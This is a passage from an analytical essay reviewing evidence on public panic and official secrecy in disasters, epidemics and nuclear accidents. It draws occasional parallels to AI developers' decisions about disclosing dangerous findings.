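*Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) surveyed 448 people in Britain, most of whom worked in public safety. Respondents rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), so 4 is neutral. The table shows how strongly each group agreed, on average, that crowds panic in emergencies and that the authorities should restrict information about the danger.

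| Group | People | Crowds panic | Restrict information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 115 | 4.07 | 2.76 |
| Civilian safety professionals | 46 | 3.86 | 3.00 |
| Football stewards | 120 | 5.77 | 3.75 |
| General public | 89 | 5.30 | 3.47 |
| Students | 78 | 5.42 | 3.38 |

The police and the safety professionals were neutral about panic in general, though they agreed that emotion overwhelms reason in an emergency crowd and that false rumours spread easily. The other three groups clearly expected panic. Across the sample, people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict information, and this belief accounted for 19% of the variation in their answers. But every group, including the three that expected panic, opposed restricting information on average.

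The survey researchers recruited people through training events, football clubs and personal contacts, so the groups may not be typical. A correlation also can't show whether expecting panic makes people favour secrecy or the other way round.

All five groups also thought the emergency services were less prone to panic than the crowd. Drury and colleagues point out that this belief supports leaving decisions to experts and keeping information from the public. Some stewards and building managers, for example, announce a fire in code ("Inspector Sands") so that only staff will understand.

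### Elite panic

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess note that people almost always attribute panic to the general public. They propose that elites may instead fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. They draw on examples including their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive". "Elite panic" is now a common name for elites' fear of public panic and the harmful decisions it produces. Drury and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Katrina, exaggerated beliefs about looting served to justify a military response when people needed humanitarian aid.

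Quarantelli and Dynes explained in 1971 how fear of panic could delay a warning. Officials who expect panic will wait until the disaster looks as harmful as the panic would be. But they take the panic for granted, and the disaster always seems less certain, so they wait until the last minute. This amounts to setting q, the chance of overreaction, far too high in the rule for weighing disclosure. An AI developer could make the same mistake in good faith.

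Officials' distrust of the public may also help cause the panic they fear. Drury and colleagues suggest that people who receive little information trust one another less and cope less well. Their supporting evidence comes from crowd policing, where heavy-handed tactics based on fear of a mob can make a peaceful crowd angry. This evidence is suggestive, but the research did not involve anyone withholding news of a danger.

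The belief in mass panic may survive, despite strong evidence against it, partly because some institutions benefit from it. Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, notes that after September 2001 the defence and intelligence establishment, security think tanks and the information technology industry all sought a larger role in managing crises at home. The belief that the public is fragile suited their plans, which put experts in charge and gave citizens little part. Tierney adds that these organisations generally did not know the research on disasters, so they may have been sincere. The case against the belief rests on the field studies, since a belief can be convenient and still be true.

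Clarke's explanation is simpler: panic is an easy thing to blame, and it shifts responsibility to the victims. When about 130 people died at a football match in Ghana in 2001, calling it a stampede drew attention away from the locked exits and from the police, who had fired tear gas into the crowd. Greer (2021), in *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, a commentary and not a study, argues that the belief also helps leaders, who can later take credit for preventing a panic that was never likely, and nobody can measure whether they did. The press may also reinforce the belief. Quarantelli remarks that journalists report the absence of panic as though panic were normal.

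### Objections to the research

Critics can reply that researchers have made panic rare by defining it strictly. Auf der Heide, for example, requires "complete disregard for others", and by that standard a man who knocks strangers aside but waits for his wife has not panicked. A different observer may count more cases. D. D. Smith was in the Tower of London in 1974 when a bomb exploded in a room holding 80 people. After interviewing survivors, Smith concluded that 20 people, a quarter of those in the room, had acted in panic and another 20 in confusion.

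The objection has some force, but much of the evidence does not depend on how "panic" is defined. Researchers recorded who pushed, who helped and how people died, and they found little selfish violence. Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, accepts that people can become aggressive and selfish when social order breaks down, but attributes this to how they come to see the situation rather than to irrational panic. Someone deciding whether to publish a finding should care about the harm people would do, whether or not it counts as panic. The research suggests that they would do little harm by stampeding, but it leaves open whether they would overreact in other ways.

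Nearly all of these disasters were also sudden and physical, while many AI dangers are slow or abstract. Panic flight needs an immediate threat, so slow dangers should produce even less of it, but they may do other kinds of damage. Auf der Heide says communities may become less united during long-lasting contamination by hazardous substances, and warns that most of the field studies took place in the United States. *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), a later research overview, maintains that the main findings go far beyond educated guesses but admits "serious gaps". Decades of work on floods and fires reveal little about how a year of frightening AI news would affect people's politics or peace of mind.

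Survivors may also make their own behaviour sound better than it was. People at the Station fire said that they had not panicked but that others had, as one would expect if some were flattering themselves. Researchers cannot interview those who died, who might have seen the worst behaviour. But Rhode Island's chief medical officer found no marks of blows on the bodies, though fighting to get out would presumably have left some. Aguirre and a colleague watched hundreds of clips of the 2017 Mexico City earthquake and saw only three or four people overcome by screaming or crying, and no violence. That analysis is preliminary, and people may film the worst moments less often. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) turns police interviews and evacuation maps from the Supper Club fire into a dataset that other researchers can use to test their theories on that much-cited case.

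The most important objection for AI is that calm people can still do great harm together, as investors can when they sell because others are selling. In the Cincinnati crush, the people at the back were neither terrified nor cruel. They needed more information, and a loudspeaker might have saved lives. But more information might not stop shoppers from emptying the shelves or depositors from hurrying to a failing bank. They may never see the people they hurt, so the loyalty people show in a smoke-filled room may do little to restrain them.

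## What do epidemics show about playing down bad news?

Epidemics resemble alarming AI news more closely than fires do. The danger is invisible, people learn of it mainly from officials and the press, and it lasts long enough for them to empty the shops, leave town or stop believing what they hear. Officials have played down several epidemics, and some said they did so to avoid panic.

### Three American cities in 1918

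Influenza reached Philadelphia in late August 1918. According to the Influenza Encyclopedia's *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania*, the city's public health director, Wilmer Krusen, told residents in September that they had nothing to fear as long as the sick were strictly isolated. Reports then spread that the Naval Hospital had taken in 400 new cases in three days. On 28 September, about 200,000 people crowded into a parade promoting war bonds. Cases rose steeply within days, and on 3 October the state ordered theatres and saloons to close. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* complained that the closures only promoted fear, and soon claimed that 99% of people who stayed calm would be spared.

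Sources disagree about how much Krusen knew. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he was well aware influenza had overwhelmed nearby army camps, but let the parade go ahead partly because he believed a quarantine might cause a general panic. The Influenza Encyclopedia calls him over-optimistic but "not a liar". It notes that Philadelphia had only a few dozen civilian cases on the eve of the parade, and that only the mayor could have cancelled it.

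Barry (2019), in *The Past Is Never Dead. It's Not Even Past*, makes the best-known case against playing down an epidemic. In 1918, national health officials called the disease ordinary influenza while people watched their neighbours die within a day. Barry argues that people then lost trust in authority and stopped helping one another. The Red Cross reported people starving because the healthy were afraid to go near the sick. Disaster researchers found that people behaved much better in fires and floods, and Barry blames official lies for the difference.

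Barry's account is too bleak, at least for Philadelphia. In an article carried by KVIA, an American broadcaster, he wrote that the city repeatedly called for volunteers and nobody came forward. But the Influenza Encyclopedia describes over 300 medical students volunteering in the hospitals, a steady stream of other volunteers, and many residents nursing their neighbours.

Barry treats San Francisco as an almost perfect control case. Its mayor, business leaders and labour leaders signed a full-page newspaper advertisement telling people to wear a mask and save their lives. When the schools closed, teachers volunteered as ambulance drivers and telephone operators, and the city kept functioning. But Barry acknowledges that San Francisco had one of the highest death rates in the country.

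New York's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, also feared panic, but this affected what he closed more than what he told people. He refused to close schools and theatres, and NYC Municipal Archives' *The Flu Epidemic of 1918* quotes his later explanation that he wanted "to keep down the danger of panic". In August his department had told New Yorkers that they had no reason for alarm. Once the epidemic arrived, however, it gave leaflets to 900,000 schoolchildren, staggered business hours to reduce crowding on public transport, and sent nurses to people's homes.

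*Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) compared 43 cities. For each city, it measured the delay between the day the death rate reached twice its normal level and the first major intervention, such as closing schools, banning gatherings or imposing quarantine.

| City | Official message that autumn | Delay in days | Excess deaths per 100,000 |
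|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Little to fear | 8 | 748 |
| San Francisco | Wear a mask and save your life | 11 | 673 |
| New York | Serious, with advice on avoiding infection | −11 (acted early) | 452 |

San Francisco was franker than Philadelphia but slower to act. Its experience is evidence that a city can hear frightening news without widespread disorder, but not that frankness saves lives. New York's low figure is also hard to interpret. *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* suggests that Copeland lied about imposing a quarantine, in which case the city didn't act early. Barry thinks many New Yorkers were immune because they had caught a milder form of the disease in the spring.

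Across the 43 cities, those that acted earlier tended to have fewer deaths, though the correlation was modest (0.37). CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) describes two other studies that also found that early measures helped. But the researchers could not tell whether the closures worked directly or by alerting people to take their own precautions. If they worked by alerting people, then alarming the public saved lives.

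### Mad cow disease

The British government had years to decide what to say about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", while officials in 1918 had only weeks. This fatal brain disease spread through British cattle in the 1980s because their feed contained the remains of other animals. Nobody knew at first whether people could catch it. The government restricted what could go into human food and repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably infected people.

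The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in 2000, when more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying of the human form of BSE. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, which left them "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that confidence in official statements about risk had suffered.

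The science was public, but as the BSE Inquiry explained, officials had failed to tell people that it had changed the assessment of the risk to humans. According to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, the assessment had changed significantly by September 1994, yet officials kept assuring people that beef was safe. One witness described these assurances as "leaning into the wind", meaning that officials were trying to balance alarmist press coverage. Some assurances left out that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses and others followed the precautions. An AI developer could make the same omission by calling a model safe without adding that this depends on safeguards that might fail.

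BSE is the most useful of these cases because the officials' motives were comparatively good. The inquiry rejected the suspicion that the agriculture ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Fear of overreaction seems to have been a real reason rather than an excuse, and it still led officials to make mistakes.

Playing down the danger of BSE also weakened the precautions against it. The government did not explain the possible danger to humans even to the people who had to carry out and enforce its rules, and the widespread belief that BSE could not hurt people made enforcement less rigorous. The ministry also kept its main BSE data from outside experts, refusing several requests from the epidemiologist Roy Anderson between 1989 and 1991. The Independent reported that when Anderson obtained the data years later, he was able to establish what effect the failure to enforce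 the cattle feed rules had had.

Earlier candour might not have saved many lives, since some victims probably caught the disease before the main controls existed. It would also have hurt farmers sooner, and the danger might have turned out not to exist. The inquiry judged the effect on trust from testimony and documents. Experiments on vaccine messages have since tested more directly how candour affects trust.

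### SARS in China

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), health experts sent the province a report marked "top secret" on 27 January 2003, but for three days nobody authorised to open it was available. Chinese rules made any infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it, so Guangdong could not warn other provinces or neighbouring Hong Kong. By the end of February, nearly half of the 900 patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were health workers.

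Silence did not keep people calm. In early January, residents of Heyuan, one of the first cities affected, rushed to buy antibiotics. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* cites local press reports of the rush and an article dismissing the virus as a rumour. The buying then spread through the province, which *The Impacts on Health, Society, and Economy of SARS and H7N9 Outbreaks* attributes to a lack of trustworthy official information. On 10 February, a circular in the local media acknowledged the disease, and its recommendations included disinfecting the air with vinegar fumes. Vinegar sold out in some cities. *Lessons from the Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Outbreak in Hong Kong* reports that some people got carbon monoxide poisoning from the charcoal they burned to heat it.

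The next day officials reported 305 cases but said the illness was under control. This calmed people for a while but also made them less careful. On 23 February the province again stopped the press from reporting on the outbreak. Beijing's city government hid its own cases for fear of a disturbance during the national legislature's meeting in March. According to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*, doctors said the authorities had moved more than 70 patients out of hospitals to hide them from visiting inspectors. On 20 April, after a retired army surgeon exposed the concealment, the government raised the number of confirmed cases in Beijing from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

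Chinese officials had several reasons to keep SARS secret besides fear of panic, including protecting economic growth and the Communist Party's image. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* quotes a Shanghai doctor who thought it worth keeping a few deaths secret "to keep things stable".

The events after 20 April are some of the best evidence for those who favor withholding bad news. Within days, Beijing residents had cleared supermarket shelves of food (PBS, 2003). Fox News' *Workers, Students Fleeing China's Capital as SARS Spreads* described a mass departure. By early May, according to BBC News' *China's migrant workers flee Sars* (2003), about a million migrant workers had gone home to Anhui province and another 800,000 to Henan, despite government appeals to stay. They could have carried the virus to places with much weaker hospitals. Leaving may have been an overreaction in that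 sense, since it put others at risk even if it was sensible for each worker.

The feared rural epidemic did not follow, and the outbreak was over by July. But a huge quarantine campaign had begun in the meantime, so nobody knows how much harm the departures would have done without it. Besides the true figures, people were reacting to the discovery that their government had misled them for months, and to quarantines that were disrupting work and daily life. Time's *How Bad Is It?* quoted a man stocking up on food because he had heard that the shops would close. He knew this was probably a rumour, but said, "right now I'd rather believe rumors than what the government tells me is true". Distrust also obstructed the response. In late April thousands of people in a town near Tianjin ransacked a building because they did not believe official assurances that it would not house SARS patients.

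### Wuhan and Washington

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group about a dangerous virus resembling SARS. *What do we believe in?*, a study of rumours during the outbreak, reports that the police reprimanded Li and seven other doctors for spreading rumours and creating panic. Li later died of COVID-19. In this case officials cited panic as a reason to punish a warning that Li's colleagues needed to protect themselves and their patients.

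On 20 January 2020 Zhong Nanshan, a prominent medical scientist, confirmed on national television that the virus passed between people. According to *Communication Mechanisms and Implications of the COVID-19 Risk Event*, this contradicted earlier statements by Wuhan's health commission and caused immediate public outrage. The government sealed off the city three days later. On 28 January China's Supreme People's Court publicly defended the eight doctors. It said people might have been better off if they had believed the partly mistaken "rumour" and, fearing SARS, worn masks and disinfected more carefully.

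Of the leaders discussed here, President Trump said most plainly that he played down an epidemic to avoid panic. On 7 February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview, that the coronavirus travelled through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. Later that month he said publicly that it would disappear, and on 9 March he publicly compared it with the ordinary flu. On 19 March he told Woodward, "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic."

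Trump withheld his own assessment of the danger, which many of his supporters would have believed over anyone else's. The danger itself was already public. Scientists were discussing it openly, and on 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), warned Americans that the disruption to their daily lives might be severe. Trump had other reasons to sound cheerful, including an election that November. Woodward published the remarks only in September, in *Rage* (2020), and critics argued that he should have done so sooner. The remarks came out too late to help anyone through the first wave, but they could still damage trust.

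It is hard to tell how many infections the cheerful tone caused, because policy and local conditions differed too. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) partly avoids this problem by comparing two programmes on the same American channel, Fox News. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus early, while Sean Hannity at first played it down. Areas where more people watched Hannity relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths in the early stages of the pandemic. The study is about television hosts rather than presidents, but it is better evidence than most that playing down a danger can lead to deaths.

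### The empty shelves of 2020

Shoppers in many countries emptied supermarket shelves in March 2020, and newspapers showed trolleys stacked with toilet paper. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021) used data from a large panel of British households that scan what they buy, and found that demand for storable goods such as pasta and cleaning products jumped in the days before the first lockdown. Most of the increase, however, came from more households than usual buying these goods, and the average amount per shopping trip rose only slightly. Kantar, the market research company that runs the panel, reported at the time that only about 3% of people buying dried pasta had bought extraordinary quantities.

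Modest purchases can empty a shop. To use invented numbers, if one household in ten normally buys a packet of pasta in a given week, and one week two in ten do, sales double without anyone hoarding. Supermarkets keep little spare stock, so the shelves are soon bare, and customers who see them have a good reason to buy early. A limit of two packets per customer does little to prevent such shortages, because they can happen even when each customer buys only one.

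This supports the concern that people can cause a shortage together even when each of them is calm. The shortage did harm people, especially those who could not afford to stock up or could not get to the shops early, and O'Connell and colleagues found that wealthier households increased their buying most. But the harm was fairly minor, because factories kept making pasta and shops refilled their shelves. Much of the buying was also reasonable preparation for weeks at home.

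Silence would not reliably have prevented the panic buying, since people in Guangdong had bought up medicines during a news blackout. Telling retailers a few days early would address the shortage more directly, by giving them time to bring in more stock. Barry credits blunt talk by Singapore's prime minister with ending panic buying there in 2020, but offers no data.

### Patients who stayed away

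Alarm did more serious damage by keeping people away from doctors. In a CDC survey from June 2020, Czeisler and colleagues estimated that 41% of American adults had delayed or avoided medical care because of concerns about COVID-19, and 12% had avoided urgent or emergency care. Another CDC study found that emergency visits for heart attacks fell by 23% in the ten weeks after the government declared a national emergency. Heart attacks are unlikely to have become that much rarer so quickly, so some people probably stayed at home with a condition doctors could have treated.

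This is stronger evidence of overreaction than the empty shelves. Someone with chest pain who avoids a hospital for fear of infection is usually choosing the greater danger. But not all the missed care was a mistake, because many clinics had cancelled routine appointments, officials were asking people to stay at home, and a waiting room was risky for someone whose complaint could wait. The surveys also don't show how many people died from missing care.

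The harm suggests that a warning should include its exceptions. Telling people to stay at home is dangerous without also telling them to call an ambulance if they have chest pain. Hiding the epidemic would have brought patients to hospitals, but also infected people who didn't know they should keep away.

### Missing successes

Readers should be cautious about generalizing from these cases, because in all of them the danger was real and the public found out. If officials keep quiet about a hundred outbreaks and ninety-five fade away, historians will write about the other five. Had BSE never infected people, the same official assurances might now be remembered as sensible calm, even though officials would have known no more than they did. A fair test would cover every decision to withhold or disclose, including those about outbreaks that faded away, but nobody has a list of them.

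Some of the missing cases would count against silence. If withholding information killed people and no one traced the deaths, the secrecy would look like a success or go unrecorded. Honest warnings that people take calmly are also easy to forget, because they make dull stories. Failed predictions of panic tend to escape scrutiny too. *Whose crisis?*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Germany, found that officials and medical staff both worried that the public would panic, but that not all the behaviour they expected occurred.

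It is hard to separate the harm caused by silence from the harm caused by bad policy. *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* notes that Hong Kong was more open than mainland China about SARS but still had a difficult outbreak and faced heavy criticism afterwards. Many secretive governments were also slow to act, and the delay alone could account for many of the deaths.

But secrecy can slow the response. Beijing's city government hid its SARS cases from the national leadership as well as the public, and on 2 April 2003 a meeting chaired by the premier relied on a health ministry briefing and declared the disease under effective control. In Britain, people enforced the BSE rules less strictly because they had not heard why the rules mattered. An AI developer could reply that it would keep a finding from the public but act on it quickly and tell everyone who had to act. None of these governments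 did that, so their failures don't show whether it would work.

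## What do nuclear accidents show about silence and overreaction?

Radiation is invisible, and most people depend on experts to tell them how dangerous it is. Officials have therefore often had to decide how much to tell the public, and inquiries and archives have since shown what those officials knew. The closest parallel to an AI capability finding, however, came from a calculation rather than an accident.

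### An unpublished worst case

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study, WASH-740, which estimated that the worst imaginable reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress had asked for the study while considering a law under which the government would insure reactor owners. That law was due to expire in 1967, and in 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the figures.

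Some AEC officials expected better safety equipment to make the new figures less disturbing, but reactors had also become much larger (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The original study assumed a plant of 100 to 200 megawatts, and the update assumed a 1,000-megawatt plant. The Brookhaven scientists assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment building. One of their estimates was 45,000 deaths. Radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and the damage could reach $17 billion.

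The AEC hoped to balance these figures by showing how unlikely such an accident was, and it hired a contractor to estimate the odds. Reactors in the United States had run for a total of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. The contractor was therefore 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year, because at that rate reactors would get through 1,500 reactor-years without one only about 5% of the time. The contractor believed the true chance was smaller but had too little data to show it. A second estimate relied heavily on judgement, and its results were so low that the AEC's staff dismissed them. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) notes that even the most pessimistic figure in this second estimate implied about one accident for a reactor that had been running since the age of the dinosaurs. AI developers have a similar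 problem when a test cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

Officials worried much more about opposition than about panic. They expected the coal industry and local campaigners to use the figures to alarm the public and slow the growth of nuclear power. But they also needed a frightening worst case, because without one Congress might ask why reactor owners needed government insurance. John Palfrey, one of the commissioners, pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as low enough for residents of large cities to bear, yet too high for the companies that built and ran the reactors.

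The AEC gradually told the public less. Clifford Beck, who led the work, initially proposed a short summary without numbers, followed some months later by a full technical report. The AEC consulted industry representatives before the public knew anything, and they asked it to withhold the results. On 18 June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter acknowledging that the consequences could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but giving no figures. A commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When the campaigner David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey, who had earlier wanted to publish it, deceptively replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

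Withholding the study did not work for long. Many people in the industry already knew about it, and in October 1965 Pesonen accused the AEC in a magazine article of suppressing it. The AEC finally released the documents in 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. People did not flee the towns around reactors afterward. According to Wellock, the AEC responded to the bad publicity by promoting a new study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, who told Congress that the old worst-case figures were "far from reality".

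Walker partly defends the AEC. The update contained no major scientific advance, so suppressing it deprived engineers of little. The AEC's fear of opposition was also reasonable, since Time later judged that the published 1957 figures had probably caused more disaffection with nuclear plants than any other argument. But this disaffection was not panic, because people were deciding whether they wanted large reactors near their cities, and the size of the worst possible accident was relevant to that decision.

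Public pressure also led the AEC to learn more about reactor risk. It commissioned Rasmussen's study partly to escape the controversy over WASH-740, and expected the chance of a core meltdown to be about one in a million. In the 1974 draft, the chance was 1 in 17,000, and much of the risk came from small leaks and human error. Both later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Greater openness in 1965 might have prompted such a study sooner, although the methods and data were much weaker then.

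### Windscale, 1957

On 10 October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale in north-west England and released radioactive iodine. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres. The local MP complained in Parliament that many hours had passed before the public knew about the accident (Hansard, 1957). *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011) finds that the press called the accident a "mishap" and played down the radioactivity, while farmers and the public worried about whether local produce was safe.

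Sir William Penney's inquiry delivered its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October 1957. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the report secret and on 8 November published what he called, in a speech recorded in Hansard, "a less technical version". In the same speech he praised the local population's "quiet confidence and absence of alarm". The full report came out only in January 1988.

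Accounts of Macmillan's motive differ. In *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017), the radiation protection specialist Richard Wakeford says that Macmillan was negotiating with the United States over nuclear cooperation and feared that the failings described in the report would jeopardise a deal. *Windscale accident papers released* (LBC/IRN, 1988) says instead that officials had warned that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. Macmillan may have had both reasons, but neither is a fear that the public would panic.

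The censorship did not stop people from protecting themselves against the main danger, contaminated milk. In 1988 the government maintained that the newly released papers contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). Ministers could also point out that the White Paper had appeared within a month of the fire. Macmillan mostly hid who was at fault, which is less serious than hiding a danger.

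Others kept secrets too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry* reports that the authorities did not tell the radiological health officials responsible for judging the health risk about a release of radioactive polonium, because mentioning it would have revealed how Britain made its hydrogen bomb. This emerged only in 1983. One estimate of the fire's eventual toll is up to 190 cancers, about 100 of them fatal, though Times & Star (2017) notes that later studies have questioned these numbers.

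### Three Mile Island, 1979

Reactor 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water early on Wednesday 28 March 1979, and part of its core melted. Officials disclosed the accident but contradicted one another. That morning the lieutenant governor, relying on the company that ran the plant, told reporters everything was under control. That afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

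On Thursday Governor Dick Thornburgh said there was "no cause for alarm", including for pregnant women and little children, according to a news report archived at Dickinson College. On Friday federal officials recommended an evacuation after misunderstanding a radiation reading taken directly above the plant. Thornburgh first advised people within ten miles to stay indoors. A few hours later, in a statement quoted by Katie Meyer of the broadcaster WITF, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend federal experts publicly debated whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The bubble could not have exploded, because there was too little oxygen.

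Thornburgh had advised about 3,400 people to leave. A telephone survey for the federal regulator estimated that 144,000 people left, or 39% of everyone living within 15 miles. This is the best-known example of a shadow evacuation, in which people leave even though the official advice does not cover them. The ratio of 42 to 1 exaggerates how far people went beyond the advice, since young children cannot leave alone and families prefer to stay together. But even allowing three or four relatives for each person advised to leave, far more people left than the advice can account for.

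Leaving the area around Three Mile Island was reasonable on the evidence then available, although it brought most people little medical benefit. The presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the radiation doses were so small that they would cause few if any extra cancers, and that the main effect on health was mental distress. Leaving cost people money and disrupted their lives for several days, but the departure was orderly and caused no known deaths. Engineers learned years later that about half the core had melted, so people who suspected that the accident was worse than officials admitted were right.

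In the telephone survey, more than four in five evacuating households cited confusing information as a reason for leaving. An even larger share said the situation seemed dangerous, so confusion was not the only cause. People also tend to explain past decisions in ways that make them look sensible. Still, when a governor says on Thursday that small children are safe and on Friday that they should leave, all other parents have reason to wonder whether the advice will change again.

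### Chernobyl, 1986

The Soviet Union habitually kept quiet about nuclear accidents. In 1957, a waste tank exploded at its Mayak weapons complex, forcing about 10,000 people from their homes. Davies notes that the government did not officially acknowledge the explosion until 1989. Fear of panic was only one reason for the secrecy, along with military security and the state's reputation.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, about three kilometres from Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people. The authorities made no public announcement that day, and children went to school. Buses began evacuating residents at 2 p.m. on Sunday, some 36 hours after the explosion. The town emptied within about three hours and without disorder, which suggests officials could have warned people much earlier. But the announcement presented the move as temporary, and many people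 took almost nothing with them. This false reassurance may have helped keep the departure quick and calm, but it also left people unprepared for losing their homes permanently.

Soviet television first mentioned the Chernobyl accident on Monday evening, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Kiev held its May Day parade as usual on 1 May. The most harmful omission was the failure to warn people promptly about milk. Many rural families kept giving their children fresh milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The UN's scientific committee on radiation reported that by 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal, among people in the affected areas who were under 18 when the accident happened. Intensive screening found some tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the committee later attributed only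 about a quarter of the cases recorded up to 2015 to radiation. Even so, a prompt warning about milk, like the one at Windscale, would have prevented many of the cancers.

Secrecy had also contributed to the explosion itself. During tests at another Soviet plant in 1983, engineers noticed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers attributed the accident to the reactor's design much more than they had in 1986, and they found that Chernobyl's operators had not known about this danger. Perhaps the most useful warning for AI developers in this history is that a finding kept from the public may also fail to reach the people operating the technology.

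### Abortions after Chernobyl

Alarm about Chernobyl did harm outside the Soviet Union. Some pregnant women in western Europe had abortions because they feared that fallout had damaged their babies, although the doses there were far below any known to harm a fetus.

The best-known study is from Greece. Because many abortions there went unrecorded, Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues compared births in early 1987 with the number expected from earlier years. January's births were 23% below expectation, and the researchers concluded that women had ended about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies. Couples deciding not to conceive because of the news could explain part of any later fall, but not much of January's, since most babies due that month had been conceived before or around the time of the accident. The 2,500 figure is inferred from the shortfall in births, so it depends on how well the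 researchers predicted the normal number.

Accounts of the accident often cite a much larger figure of 100,000 to 200,000 abortions across western Europe, usually attributing it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That figure deserves little confidence, because the national studies that used birth or abortion records suggest far smaller totals, though their results vary. Researchers in Sweden found no rise in legal abortions, even though parts of the country received heavy fallout.

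Greece and Sweden differed in how people got their advice. Trichopoulos and colleagues described conflicting data and false rumours in the first weeks, and wrote that some Greek obstetricians recommended abortion or felt unable to refuse anxious patients. The doctors' misconceptions soon cleared up. Better information for doctors would probably have prevented many of these abortions. But the two countries also differed in other ways, including their health systems and the public's trust in officials, so the comparison doesn't prove that advice explains the difference in abortions.

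### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. That evening, the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave. It extended the order to ten kilometres early the next morning and to twenty by that night. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town had known of the accident when the first order went out. Many people left not knowing they would be away for long, and some had to move several times.

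Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for forecasting where radioactive material would drift. It relied on measurements of how much material was escaping, which the power failure had cut off, so operators ran it with an assumed release. This could show the likely direction of the plume but not the dose. The government first published a SPEEDI map on 23 March, more than a week after it had passed forecasts to the US military. Meanwhile, thousands of people from Namie had taken refuge in a district to the north-west, the direction in which the wind carried the worst of the fallout on 15 March. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said in May that officials had held back data because they feared panic.

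The inquiries disagreed about how much this mattered. The parliamentary commission thought the forecasts were too unreliable to have guided the first evacuation orders. The government's investigation committee concluded that even the rough maps could have helped towns choose a better direction and time to leave. The committee has the stronger argument, at least about Namie, because people who are already leaving cannot wait for perfect data, and a map that shows only the wind's effect is more useful to them than no map.

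Officials were also careful with words. On 12 March 2011 a spokesman for the nuclear regulator said that fuel might be melting, and his superiors soon replaced him. The plant's owner, TEPCO, did not publicly confirm a meltdown until May. In 2016 a panel that TEPCO had appointed reported that the company's president had told staff on 14 March 2011 not to use the word. By that day TEPCO had estimated that more than half of one reactor's fuel was damaged, and its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5%.

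The undisclosed worst-case scenario is the best argument for temporary silence in the nuclear record. On 25 March Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government a study of what would happen if the crisis spread to the plant's other reactors and fuel pools. Compulsory relocation might extend to 170 kilometres from the plant, and people up to 250 kilometres away, an area that included much of greater Tokyo, might wish to leave. The government kept the study secret for months, and officials later said they had wanted to avoid needless worry. Tens of millions of people trying to leave Tokyo could have caused many deaths, and the scenario never came true. But this does not explain why the government kept the study secret well after the danger had eased, or why it could not have published the conditions that would trigger an evacuation.

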